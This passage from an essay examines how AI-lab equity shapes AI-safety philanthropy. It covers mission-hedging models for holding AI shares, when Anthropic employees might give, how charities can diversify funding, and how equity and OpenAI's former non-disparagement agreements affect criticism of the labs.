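Here U is the value of an extra dollar to the foundation, and rⱼ and rₖ are the two returns. This is the same identity as before, applied to a choice between two investments. The foundation gains if j pays more when money is most useful and loses if j has a lower average return.

The covariance favours the harmful company only if an extra dollar does more good when the problem is worse. Roth Tran gives two ways this can happen. The damage may accelerate, as when a species loses the last part of its habitat, or the remedy may work in proportion to the problem. For example, an advertising campaign that persuades 5% of smokers to quit helps twice as many people if there are twice as many smokers.

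The basic model also assumes that buying the shares doesn't increase smoking. The strategy suits only donors with a narrow aim. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that it was "a specific strategy for specific foundations" and that she was not arguing against divestment in general.

Hauke Hillebrandt extended the idea to individuals, governments and careers in *A generalized strategy of mission hedging*. In his example, a climate charity has $1 million to invest, and mild and severe warming are equally likely. Each $1,000 the charity spends buys 10 years of healthy life if warming is mild and 100 if it is severe. A diversified portfolio earns $50,000 in either case, which buys 2,750 healthy years on average. Fossil-fuel shares earn $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe. Their profit averages only $35,000, but it buys 3,050 healthy years on average.

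The gain is about 11%, even though the money becomes ten times as useful in the severe world. If it became only twice as useful, the diversified portfolio would do better, producing 750 healthy years to the hedge's 650. The hedge lowers average profit by $15,000 a year, and a moderate change in urgency doesn't make up for that.

Hillebrandt also applies hedging to jobs. Someone worried about a harmful company could join it, build up skills and influence, and use them against the harm if the company grows. An employee who holds lab shares and plans to fund safety work is in a similar position. But Hillebrandt warns that hedging can backfire when the investor's contribution makes the company grow, as with early money for a start-up. An employee's labour may make the lab grow in this way, even if her shareholding doesn't.

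### How much AI stock a donor should want

Roth Tran's result implies that some donors should hold extra shares in the harmful industry, but not how many shares. Michael Dickens tried to estimate the amount in *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing*. Mission-correlated investing is the general name for holding assets that pay most in the worlds where a donor's money would do most good.

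He first asks which portfolio would be best for an ordinary investor, then how much of a hedge to add. With the simplest version of his assumptions, the share of the portfolio to put in the hedge is

w = ρσ_b / (γσ_h).

Here ρ is the correlation between the hedge and the problem, from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link), and σ_b and σ_h measure how much the problem and the hedge vary from year to year. The last term, γ, measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as the total grows. At γ = 1, doubling the money halves the value of the next dollar, as in the crowding rule used earlier, and at a higher γ the value falls by more.

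Suppose AI progress varies by 15% a year, a group of AI shares varies by 25%, the correlation between them is 0.3, and γ is 1.5. Then w = 0.3 × 0.15 / (1.5 × 0.25), or 12%. A single company's shares vary much more. If Anthropic's vary by 80% a year, which is a guess, w falls to about 4%. Both figures are rough because the formula leaves out any correlation between the hedge and the rest of the market.

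Many Anthropic employees have nearly all their wealth in Anthropic. Even those who believe in mission hedging should sell most of their shares when they can. Dickens reached a similar conclusion for donors who hold a lot of one stock for historical reasons. In his model, they gain more by moving the next dollar into a diversified portfolio than into a hedge. He calls this the model's most robust result, though a different view of how money becomes more useful could reverse it.

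Dickens later applied the model to AI and became less keen on hedging. He found that semiconductor shares correlated at only 0.17 with progress on AI benchmarks between 2008 and 2021, barely above the S&P 500's 0.15. Across all industries, the correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns averaged 0.21. He was about 70% confident that AI safety donors should not move their next dollar into a hedge, mainly because a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money had a better return for the same risk.

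Those figures come from before the boom, when no frontier lab had public shares and AI was a small part of Google's business. The share price of a lab that sells little except AI should track AI progress more closely than a chip index did in 2012. But the price movements of November and December 2026 give no reason to assume a correlation near 1.

Another effective altruist made a more favourable estimate. If AI shares return 20% a year in a world where AI arrives soon, and money is ten times as useful there, holding them is as valuable as earning about an extra 2% a year. Someone pointed out in reply that large swings reduce compound growth. A share that falls by half and then rises by half is still down 25%. With the same average yearly return, a portfolio that varies by 30% a year would grow at 1.6% and one that varies by 15% would grow at 5%, a difference larger than the 2% gain.

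Some people object that buying AI shares helps the companies they fear. When an investor buys shares on Nasdaq, the money goes to the previous owner, so the company gains only if the purchase pushes up the price. In a discussion of *A generalized strategy of mission hedging*, one commenter estimated that donors would have to give up around $10 billion to cut the output of the largest technology companies by 1%, and thought donors could find a better use for the money. Dickens was less sure that the harm is negligible. For an employee who already owns the shares, the objection is at most another small reason to sell.

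### Worlds in which the money comes too late

All these models assume that money becomes more useful as the problem gets worse. With AI, that may be true only up to a point. If progress becomes fast enough, no amount of money will produce useful research in time, however high the share price.

Suppose three outcomes are equally likely. If AI disappoints, a share is worth $20 and each dollar donated does 1 unit of good. If AI advances quickly but leaves time to act, a share is worth $160 and each dollar does 2 units. If AI advances so quickly that money can't help, a share is worth $400 and each dollar does nothing. Multiplying the average share price of $193 by the average of 1 unit per dollar would give 193 units of good per share, but the actual average is only about 113, because more than two-thirds of the expected price comes from the outcome in which money can't help.

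A donor may want the opposite of a hedge, which Dickens calls mission leveraging. It means holding assets that pay most when the world is going well. If safety research has a real chance only when AI advances slowly, the donor wants more money in that case, and AI shares are the wrong asset to hold.

*Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* raises the separate worry that AI shares could crash just when donations may be needed most, if advanced AI starts to go badly. A serious accident at Anthropic, for example, could lead governments to halt its sales and also make independent safety testing far more valuable. The post also gives the counterargument that a crash would more likely mean AI had turned out less powerful than investors hoped, in which case safety work could wait.

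The evidence from 2026 favours the counterargument for ordinary falls in share prices. The largest drops came amid doubts about profits, spending and interest rates, while the calls for a slowdown and OpenAI's second pause moved most AI shares by only a few per cent. But no lab has yet had an accident large enough to stop its business, so these falls are little evidence about the case the post describes.

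### When every donor holds the same stock

Whether the covariance is positive for AI safety depends mostly on how strong crowding is. We can test this roughly with the earlier estimates of the field's funding, which were about $1.85 billion a year from other funders plus $2.2 billion from Anthropic staff, assuming the IPO price and a 10% payout rate.

At $160 a share, the staff money would grow to about $4.2 billion a year, bringing the field's total to $6.1 billion. At $20, it would shrink to about $0.5 billion and the total would be $2.4 billion. If doubling the field's funding halves the value of the next dollar, a dollar would do about two and a half times as much good at $20 a share as at $160. For the covariance to be positive, fast progress would have to make safety work more than two and a half times as urgent.

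Other funders' money would also shrink in a slump, since Coefficient Giving's main donors were early investors in Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is almost entirely OpenAI stock. If these and other outside funders gave half as much in the slump, the field would have about $1.5 billion, and a dollar given then would do more than four times as much good as in the boom. That is about the same difference as in the second example, where a share does 60 units of good.

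If crowding is weaker, so that doubling the funding cuts the value of the next dollar by only 30%, a dollar given in the slump is worth about 1.6 times as much as one given in the boom, instead of two and a half times. Doubling the urgency would then make the boom dollar more valuable. On balance, though, a donor who expects most of the field's new money to come from AI shares should assume that her own shares will do the least good per dollar when they are worth the most.

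This is a reason to look at all donors' holdings together. *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* recommends that a philanthropist consider the combined portfolio of everyone who shares her aims and invest in whatever would improve it. For AI safety, that portfolio already has far more AI stock than any of the formulas would justify, so one more donor would be more useful holding almost anything else.

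An employee who sells $1 million of Anthropic shares and buys bonds does little to protect the field's budget, because the field's donors have $65.7 billion in staff pledges and matching funds. If the shares collapse, the budget still will too. But her own money will be there when a dollar does the most good, so the sale can be well worth making. Only large holders, or thousands of employees acting separately, could make the field's income steady.

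Moving money into Nvidia or another AI company would add little diversification. The two companies' shares moved in opposite directions on some days in 2026, but fear about AI spending hurt both. Even a broad American index fund now depends heavily on AI. On 4 December the S&P 500 was down 1.4% by the afternoon, and Nvidia contributed most to the fall. Government bonds, cash and shares in companies outside technology would better protect a charitable budget.

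### Giving at once or holding

An employee with a donor-advised fund can decide separately when to give shares to the fund, when to sell them, and when to grant the money to projects. If she waits to give, she may change her mind, or the match may change. If she waits to sell, she is betting on Anthropic's share price. If she waits to grant the money, she is betting that better projects will come along.

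One reason to spend soon is that each extra dollar does less good as the field's funding grows. If yearly funding rises from $1.85 billion to $4 billion once most Anthropic staff can give, an extra dollar will do less than half as much good by the same rule. A share worth $126 now would have to reach about $270 to do as much good then as it could now.

Short timelines (the belief that AI will transform the world within a few years) strengthen the case for giving sooner. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that it becomes too late for a donor's money to matter. Delaying a gift by three years would then cut its expected value by about half, so the shares would have to double to make up for the delay. If share prices are highest in the worlds where it becomes too late, even a doubling on average would not be enough.

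On the same assumption, waiting six months for the lock-up to end reduces the gift's value by about 11%. That loss is tolerable for most research, but the money may arrive too late for work with a deadline, such as testing a model before its release in February 2027, preparing evidence for a law that is about to go to a vote, or keeping together a team whose grant runs out in January. Someone who starts a fellowship in autumn 2027 may not lead a project until 2029, so delaying money for training new researchers matters most to a donor who thinks 2029 will be too late.

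The best argument for holding the shares is that investors may underestimate AI. Many lab employees expect faster progress than investors do, and if they are right, the shares are cheap. Dickens separates this argument from hedging because the bet would also make sense for a selfish investor. In his model, AI shares would have to beat the wider market by 1 to 10 percentage points a year to justify extra holdings, depending mainly on what else the donor could buy. Employees may be right about the technology and still lose the bet, since a rival could capture the profits.

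Another reason to delay some grants is that AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves, so a dollar of computing power could buy far more safety work in 2028 than in 2026. The donor doesn't need to keep Anthropic shares while waiting. A fund that holds cash can buy the same computing power in 2028, and it will still have the money if Anthropic has done badly.

Most employees also keep a large stake in Anthropic after giving. The employee who joined in January 2025 with 48,000 shares will still have 15,000 unvested at the end of 2027. If she plans to donate part of those as they vest, her future giving already rises and falls with the share price, so it makes sense for her fund to sell the 5,400 shares she gives in 2027, and the company's matching shares, as soon as it can. Waiting for a better price would also be risky while more shares are coming out of the lock-up.

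### Giving from salary, or borrowing

An employee who can't yet sell her shares can still give from her salary. Such a gift gets no share match, so $20,000 given in December 2026 has to do at least twice as much good per dollar as a later gift of shares matched 1:1, or four times as much as one matched 3:1. It may easily do so for a project that would otherwise close, but it makes less sense as a small addition to the budget of a large organisation that has just received a multi-year grant.

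Borrowing allows a larger early gift but costs much more than the interest. Suppose an employee borrows $50,000 at 10% and repays $52,500 after six months by selling shares that cost her almost nothing. After tax at California's top rates, she has to sell about $83,500 of shares. If she had given those shares instead, a charity would have received $167,000 with a 1:1 match, or $334,000 with a 3:1 match. To do as much good as the later gift, the early $50,000 has to do more than three times as much good per dollar with the 1:1 match and almost seven times as much with the 3:1 match.

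The comparison is less unfavorable if she has already pledged as many shares as the company will match, or if she holds RSUs on which she has already paid income tax. But lenders may refuse locked-up shares as security, and lock-up agreements often forbid using them that way. If she does get the loan, she must repay it from her own money, not from her donor-advised fund, and she still owes the full amount if the price falls to $20. Few employees should take that risk for a gift they could make from savings.

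Two donors can often solve the problem more cheaply. A foundation with cash could pay a nonprofit's 2027 budget, and the employee could take over in 2028, when her fund has sold its shares. Neither has to borrow, and the employee keeps the match. The foundation has to trust her to follow through, so it would be better protected if she moved her shares into the fund first.

### What grantees can do

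A charity can't make its donors diversify, but it can limit its losses by relying less on those who don't and by holding a reserve. Suppose a charity has a budget of $1.2 million and gets 70% of it from people whose giving depends on Anthropic's share price. If the price fell from $160 to $20 and those gifts fell in proportion, the charity would lose $735,000, or about 61% of its income. If only 30% of its budget came from such donors, it would lose $315,000. In either case, it would need a reserve equal to the loss to get through one year without cutting staff.

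The simplest protection is for the charity to ask for several years of funding early, in cash. A donor who feels rich when shares are at $160 can fund both 2027 and 2028, and the charity can put the money in short-term government bonds. If it receives shares, it can sell them as soon as it is allowed to. A small nonprofit that keeps its payroll money in Anthropic shares is making the same bet as its donors, and it is much less able to absorb a loss. Some donors may still want it to hold the shares because they expect the price to rise.

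Money from outside the technology industry would help more. *Funding diversification for mid large EA organizations* includes a comment that many groups linked to effective altruism don't try to reach other funders. Building those relationships can take years and distracts from the work. But the commenter thinks outside money takes less away from other good projects, because a dollar from a donor inside the movement would probably have gone to one anyway. Foundations and governments that don't depend on AI shares are also more likely to keep paying in a slump.

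Safety groups have the least incentive to look for outside funders during a boom. A director who can raise $1 million from three Anthropic employees in a month has little reason to spend a year seeking $200,000 from a health foundation. But if the shares crash, every safety group will approach the same few outside funders at once, so the director would do better to start looking while the employees are still rich.

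## How holding lab equity affects what donors and grantees say

A director whose budget depends on three Anthropic employees has a reason to soften public criticism of Anthropic. The employees could lose unvested shares if they criticise the company and it dismisses them, and they may prefer to fund work that doesn't threaten its value. Leaked documents provide good evidence that OpenAI used equity to discourage criticism, but most of the worry about donors and grantees is still based on their incentives rather than direct evidence.

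### What an employee can lose by speaking out

At the end of 2027, the employee with the 48,000 shares will still have 15,000 unvested, worth $1.89 million at $126 each. If she has a 5% chance of being fired for criticising Anthropic in public, her expected loss is about $95,000.

Her criticism might also push down the share price, but this matters much less to her. If she still holds all 48,000 shares, and there is one chance in a thousand that her words take 10% off the price, her expected loss is about $600. The founders, by contrast, hold about 240 million shares each on average, so a 10% fall would cost each of them about $3 billion, and investors pay attention to what they say.

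Employees who pledge their shares to charity still have a motive to protect the share price. At $126 a share, staff pledges and the match come to almost $100 billion, so a 1% fall costs charities about $1 billion. Even an employee who doesn't care about her own wealth can tell herself that complaining publicly would take money from safety research. This is a poor excuse for most staff, since they are very unlikely to move the price.

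### OpenAI's exit agreements

From 2019, OpenAI's exit terms put at risk equity that employees had already earned. A separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their vested units, according to a Vox report that Hasnain quotes. The release barred them from ever criticising OpenAI and from telling anyone about the agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* explains that it also made them liable, without limit, for any damage they caused by breaking it. Business Insider reported that an employment lawyer called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

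Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2024. He had lost trust in the company's leaders and wanted to be free to criticise them later, though he didn't yet know what he would say. He estimated that the equity he was giving up was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He could give his opinion of OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from revealing its secrets.

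People who admired Kokotajlo's decision not to sign discussed online whether he would have done more good by signing and donating the money. If the equity had been worth $2 million (a made-up figure), it would have paid for almost seven researcher-years before tax. One person replied that signing such an agreement should disqualify someone from leading work on AI safety or policy, and that Kokotajlo had a good chance of doing that kind of work.

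Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he apologised for the clause and said he hadn't known about it but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said his team had noticed the clause about a month earlier.

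Vox then published company documents that cast doubt on these accounts. Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day deadline. Altman had signed papers in April 2023 that gave the company handling OpenAI's equity sweeping powers over the units. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took this as a sign that Altman knew. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, but it makes his denial harder to believe. OpenAI could also pressure departing employees without cancelling their units, by excluding them from tender offers.

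On 23 May, OpenAI told current and former staff that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the holder had signed. It apologised and dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers. NBC Los Angeles reported that it also released former staff from the ban, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), this freed a majority of past employees. Kokotajlo kept his equity after all, and hundreds of other people regained the right to criticise OpenAI, which he could not have achieved with a donation.

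The number of people the agreements had silenced is harder to establish. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people may have signed, but many may have had no criticism to make. One signer, who later worked at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote that fear of a financial penalty had never affected their decisions. Another wanted to announce that OpenAI had lifted the ban, but first had to ask permission to mention that the agreement existed.

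Former staff did become more outspoken. In June 2024 Kokotajlo helped organise a public letter about safety at AI companies. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that he made only one specific complaint, about a Microsoft release of GPT-4 that Microsoft said it had tested properly. It suggested that the agreements staff sign when they join might explain the lack of detail. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 twelve former employees asked to support Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI and accused the company of betraying its mission. Under the old terms, a signer could have lost her vested equity for doing so.

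### Anthropic's exit terms

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company never made vested equity depend on silence. However, its standard severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States did ban criticism. Anthropic began removing these bans after the OpenAI scandal, and McCandlish said that anyone who had agreed to one was free to say so. He added that Anthropic would keep its own promises to former staff, for example in mutual agreements.

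Some of these agreements had also been secret. Neel Nanda, a researcher who left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months, signed one in exchange for cash. He had no equity to lose, and later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak. Anthropic released him from the agreement when he asked.

Offering departing employees extra money for their silence puts less pressure on them than threatening pay they have already earned, because they can refuse and be no worse off. But the secrecy misled outsiders in the same way, since anyone who noticed that former Anthropic staff rarely complained could not know that the company had paid some of them not to.

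### Jacob Coxon, and critics who stayed

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years working on model training at the two companies, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. He said he had been at Anthropic for four months, and its staff must stay for six before any shares vest, as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026).

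Staying the two extra months that news reports stressed would have earned him only a small part of his grant. If he had $2 million of shares vesting evenly over four years, an eighth of them, worth $250,000 at the grant price, would have vested at six months. He would have had to stay another three and a half years to get the rest.

Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. He still owns OpenAI equity, so he isn't financially neutral, but his criticism applied to OpenAI too. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but he worried that competition would lead it to do so later.

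Others have spoken out without leaving. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who helped fund Timaeus, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc wrote in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). He put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, unless governments regulate it more strictly or the labs agree to slow down. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70%. In July, other lab employees had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", while holding equity.

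These cases show that equity doesn't silence everyone, even on a subject that could hurt the share price. They are weaker evidence that staff feel free to criticise their own employer. Four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei called for slower development, so an Anthropic employee who warns about AI in general is close to the company's own position. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan is better evidence, but he is a senior researcher, and a new hire might feel less safe saying it.

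Former employees can also worry about their shares. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up OpenAI equity was a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he was "stressing" about it. In the same interview, he argued that AI labs capture only a small part of the value their models create, so the worry hadn't kept him from discussing their weaknesses.

### Which work donors may avoid

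Some people in effective altruism expect donors who work at AI companies to avoid funding groups that threaten those companies. One, quoted by Transformer, predicted that such donors would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful models, is the sort of group that might lose funding. Holly Elmore, who runs its American branch, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

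That is an accusation from a rejected applicant, and Coefficient Giving may have turned PauseAI down because it thought the campaign would not work. Most Anthropic staff would probably decline to fund PauseAI even if they were paid only in cash, because someone who wants the company to stop building stronger models is unlikely to work there.

Anthropic staff have donated to politicians who support AI regulation, which is some evidence against the prediction. But Anthropic itself gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who support AI safety regulation, so its staff were not opposing their employer. A better test would be whether employees fund different groups after they sell their shares. If they don't, their beliefs probably affect their donations more than their equity does.

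Holden Karnofsky has argued for measures that help AI companies reduce risk without slowing them down. Critics call this motivated reasoning because of his ties to Anthropic. His argument could still be right, because companies are more likely to adopt a safety measure that doesn't slow them down much. But an employee who funds only such measures should ask whether she would choose them if she owned no shares.

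### Pressure on grantees

The conflict is most serious for groups that judge the labs. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends that AI companies have independent organisations review their safety claims, and requires those reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to nonprofits that might do these reviews. A reviewer that accepts and keeps Anthropic shares would have a financial interest. One that receives cash from employees would own no part of the company, but it may hope for another gift.

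Safety groups have different rules on taking money from AI labs and their employees, according to Transformer. METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and says it is usually stricter in practice. Epoch AI accepts money from the labs. The Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI have not published a policy on gifts from lab employees.

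None of this shows that a grantee has softened a report to please a donor. Even groups that refuse the money may hold back for other reasons. The METR researcher who had signed OpenAI's exit agreement thought confidentiality was one of the main obstacles to criticism, along with the labs' informal power. A lab can become less willing to work with a critic, or make things harder for the critic's colleagues. An evaluator that needs early access to a model has to stay on good terms with the company that built it, regardless of who funds the evaluator.

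Fundraising puts milder pressures on charities of every kind. Each charity gains by approaching Anthropic employees directly, but all of them are worse off if every charity does it. If 200 charities each spend two hours pitching to each of 50 employees, they use 20,000 hours of staff time, and each employee hears 400 hours of pitches.

Charities may also mislead donors. One person who has worked with major donors for years says it is fairly common for fundraisers to describe a project in terms of whatever the donor cares about, or to ask for advice when they really want money. A donor who discovers this will probably trust the next charity less. Friendships can change too. A foundation employee has said that people listened to him more attentively and laughed more at his jokes after he took the job.

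Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, an animal welfare charity, told the Associated Press that his group had tried to be "gentle and slow and respectful" with Anthropic staff, KSL reported. He had been in touch with only a couple of employees and thought relationships with donors' philanthropic advisers might matter more. Relying on advisers saves employees time, but it makes charities that don't know the advisers less likely to be considered.

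### Critics of the new wealth

Some outsiders object to effective altruists having this much money. *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) argues that members of the movement believe they know better than everyone else where their money should go. Shultz thinks the movement encourages some people in technology to rationalise their selfishness, with Sam Bankman-Fried as the most notorious example. He also objects to Dario Amodei's old blog post about his donations, which compared how bad it is for an adult and an infant to die.

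The blog post is the weakest part of his case. Amodei was choosing between a tuberculosis charity and a vaccination charity, and anyone making that choice is deciding whom to help, whether or not they use numbers. The complaint about power is stronger. Transformer notes that many of the people who monitor Anthropic already share a worldview with its staff, and billions of dollars from those staff would make that worldview more dominant. This would still be a problem if the donors sold every share, because sincere donors could all be wrong about the same thing.

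Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a severe critic of effective altruism, is less worried about the donors' motives. He expects Anthropic employees to mostly keep their pledges, and would be "very enthusiastic" if they used the money to improve their own industry, which they know better than anyone. But he warns that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky. One reader of the article similarly called the conflict of interest at safety groups an important problem, but saw little reason to worry about large gifts to well-vetted charities.

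### What the remedies cost

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally, a spokesperson told the New York Times, according to KSL. This was a large and permanent financial sacrifice, but the nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Outsiders can't check what it does with the shares because Moskovitz and Tuna haven't named it. An employee can do something similar by giving her vested shares to a donor-advised fund, but she can't transfer her unvested shares, which she would lose if Anthropic dismissed her.

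Selling equity removes the holder's financial interest in the share price. The METR researcher sold all their OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a real or apparent conflict with METR's work, and would have sold it earlier if OpenAI had allowed more sales. Selling early can be very expensive. Anthropic staff who sold in 2025 missed an almost fifteenfold rise in the price. An employee who plans to donate can now avoid the tax and keep the match by giving the shares to a fund that sells them immediately. The fund then misses any later rise in the price and avoids any fall.

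Giving through an independent grantmaker means the charity doesn't have to please the employee. This works less well if the grantmaker is hoping for her next gift, so she should commit several years of money at the start and give up any say over the grants. She then has little recourse if the grantmaker chooses badly. The field also loses her technical judgement, and if too many employees choose the same fund, their donations will all miss the projects it overlooks.

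Disclosure is the cheapest option. Transformer tells readers that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so they can allow for this when reading its coverage of Coefficient Giving. But disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it, and donors who are publicly named will get more pitches. A charity could avoid the extra pitches by publishing the share of its income that comes from each lab's employees, without naming them.

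A mix of funders protects a charity's independence only if the funders are independent of one another. Suppose a group gets 20% of its money from Anthropic staff and 50% from a foundation that gets most of its money from the same people. If the group published a report criticizing Anthropic, it could lose up to 70% of its income.

Some groups refuse donations from employees of frontier AI companies, including the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer. If an evaluator turns down $3 million a year from Anthropic staff and can raise only $2 million elsewhere, it loses $1 million a year, enough to pay just over three researchers. That is probably too much for a group that trains new researchers to give up, but reasonable for one that tells the public whether Claude is safe.
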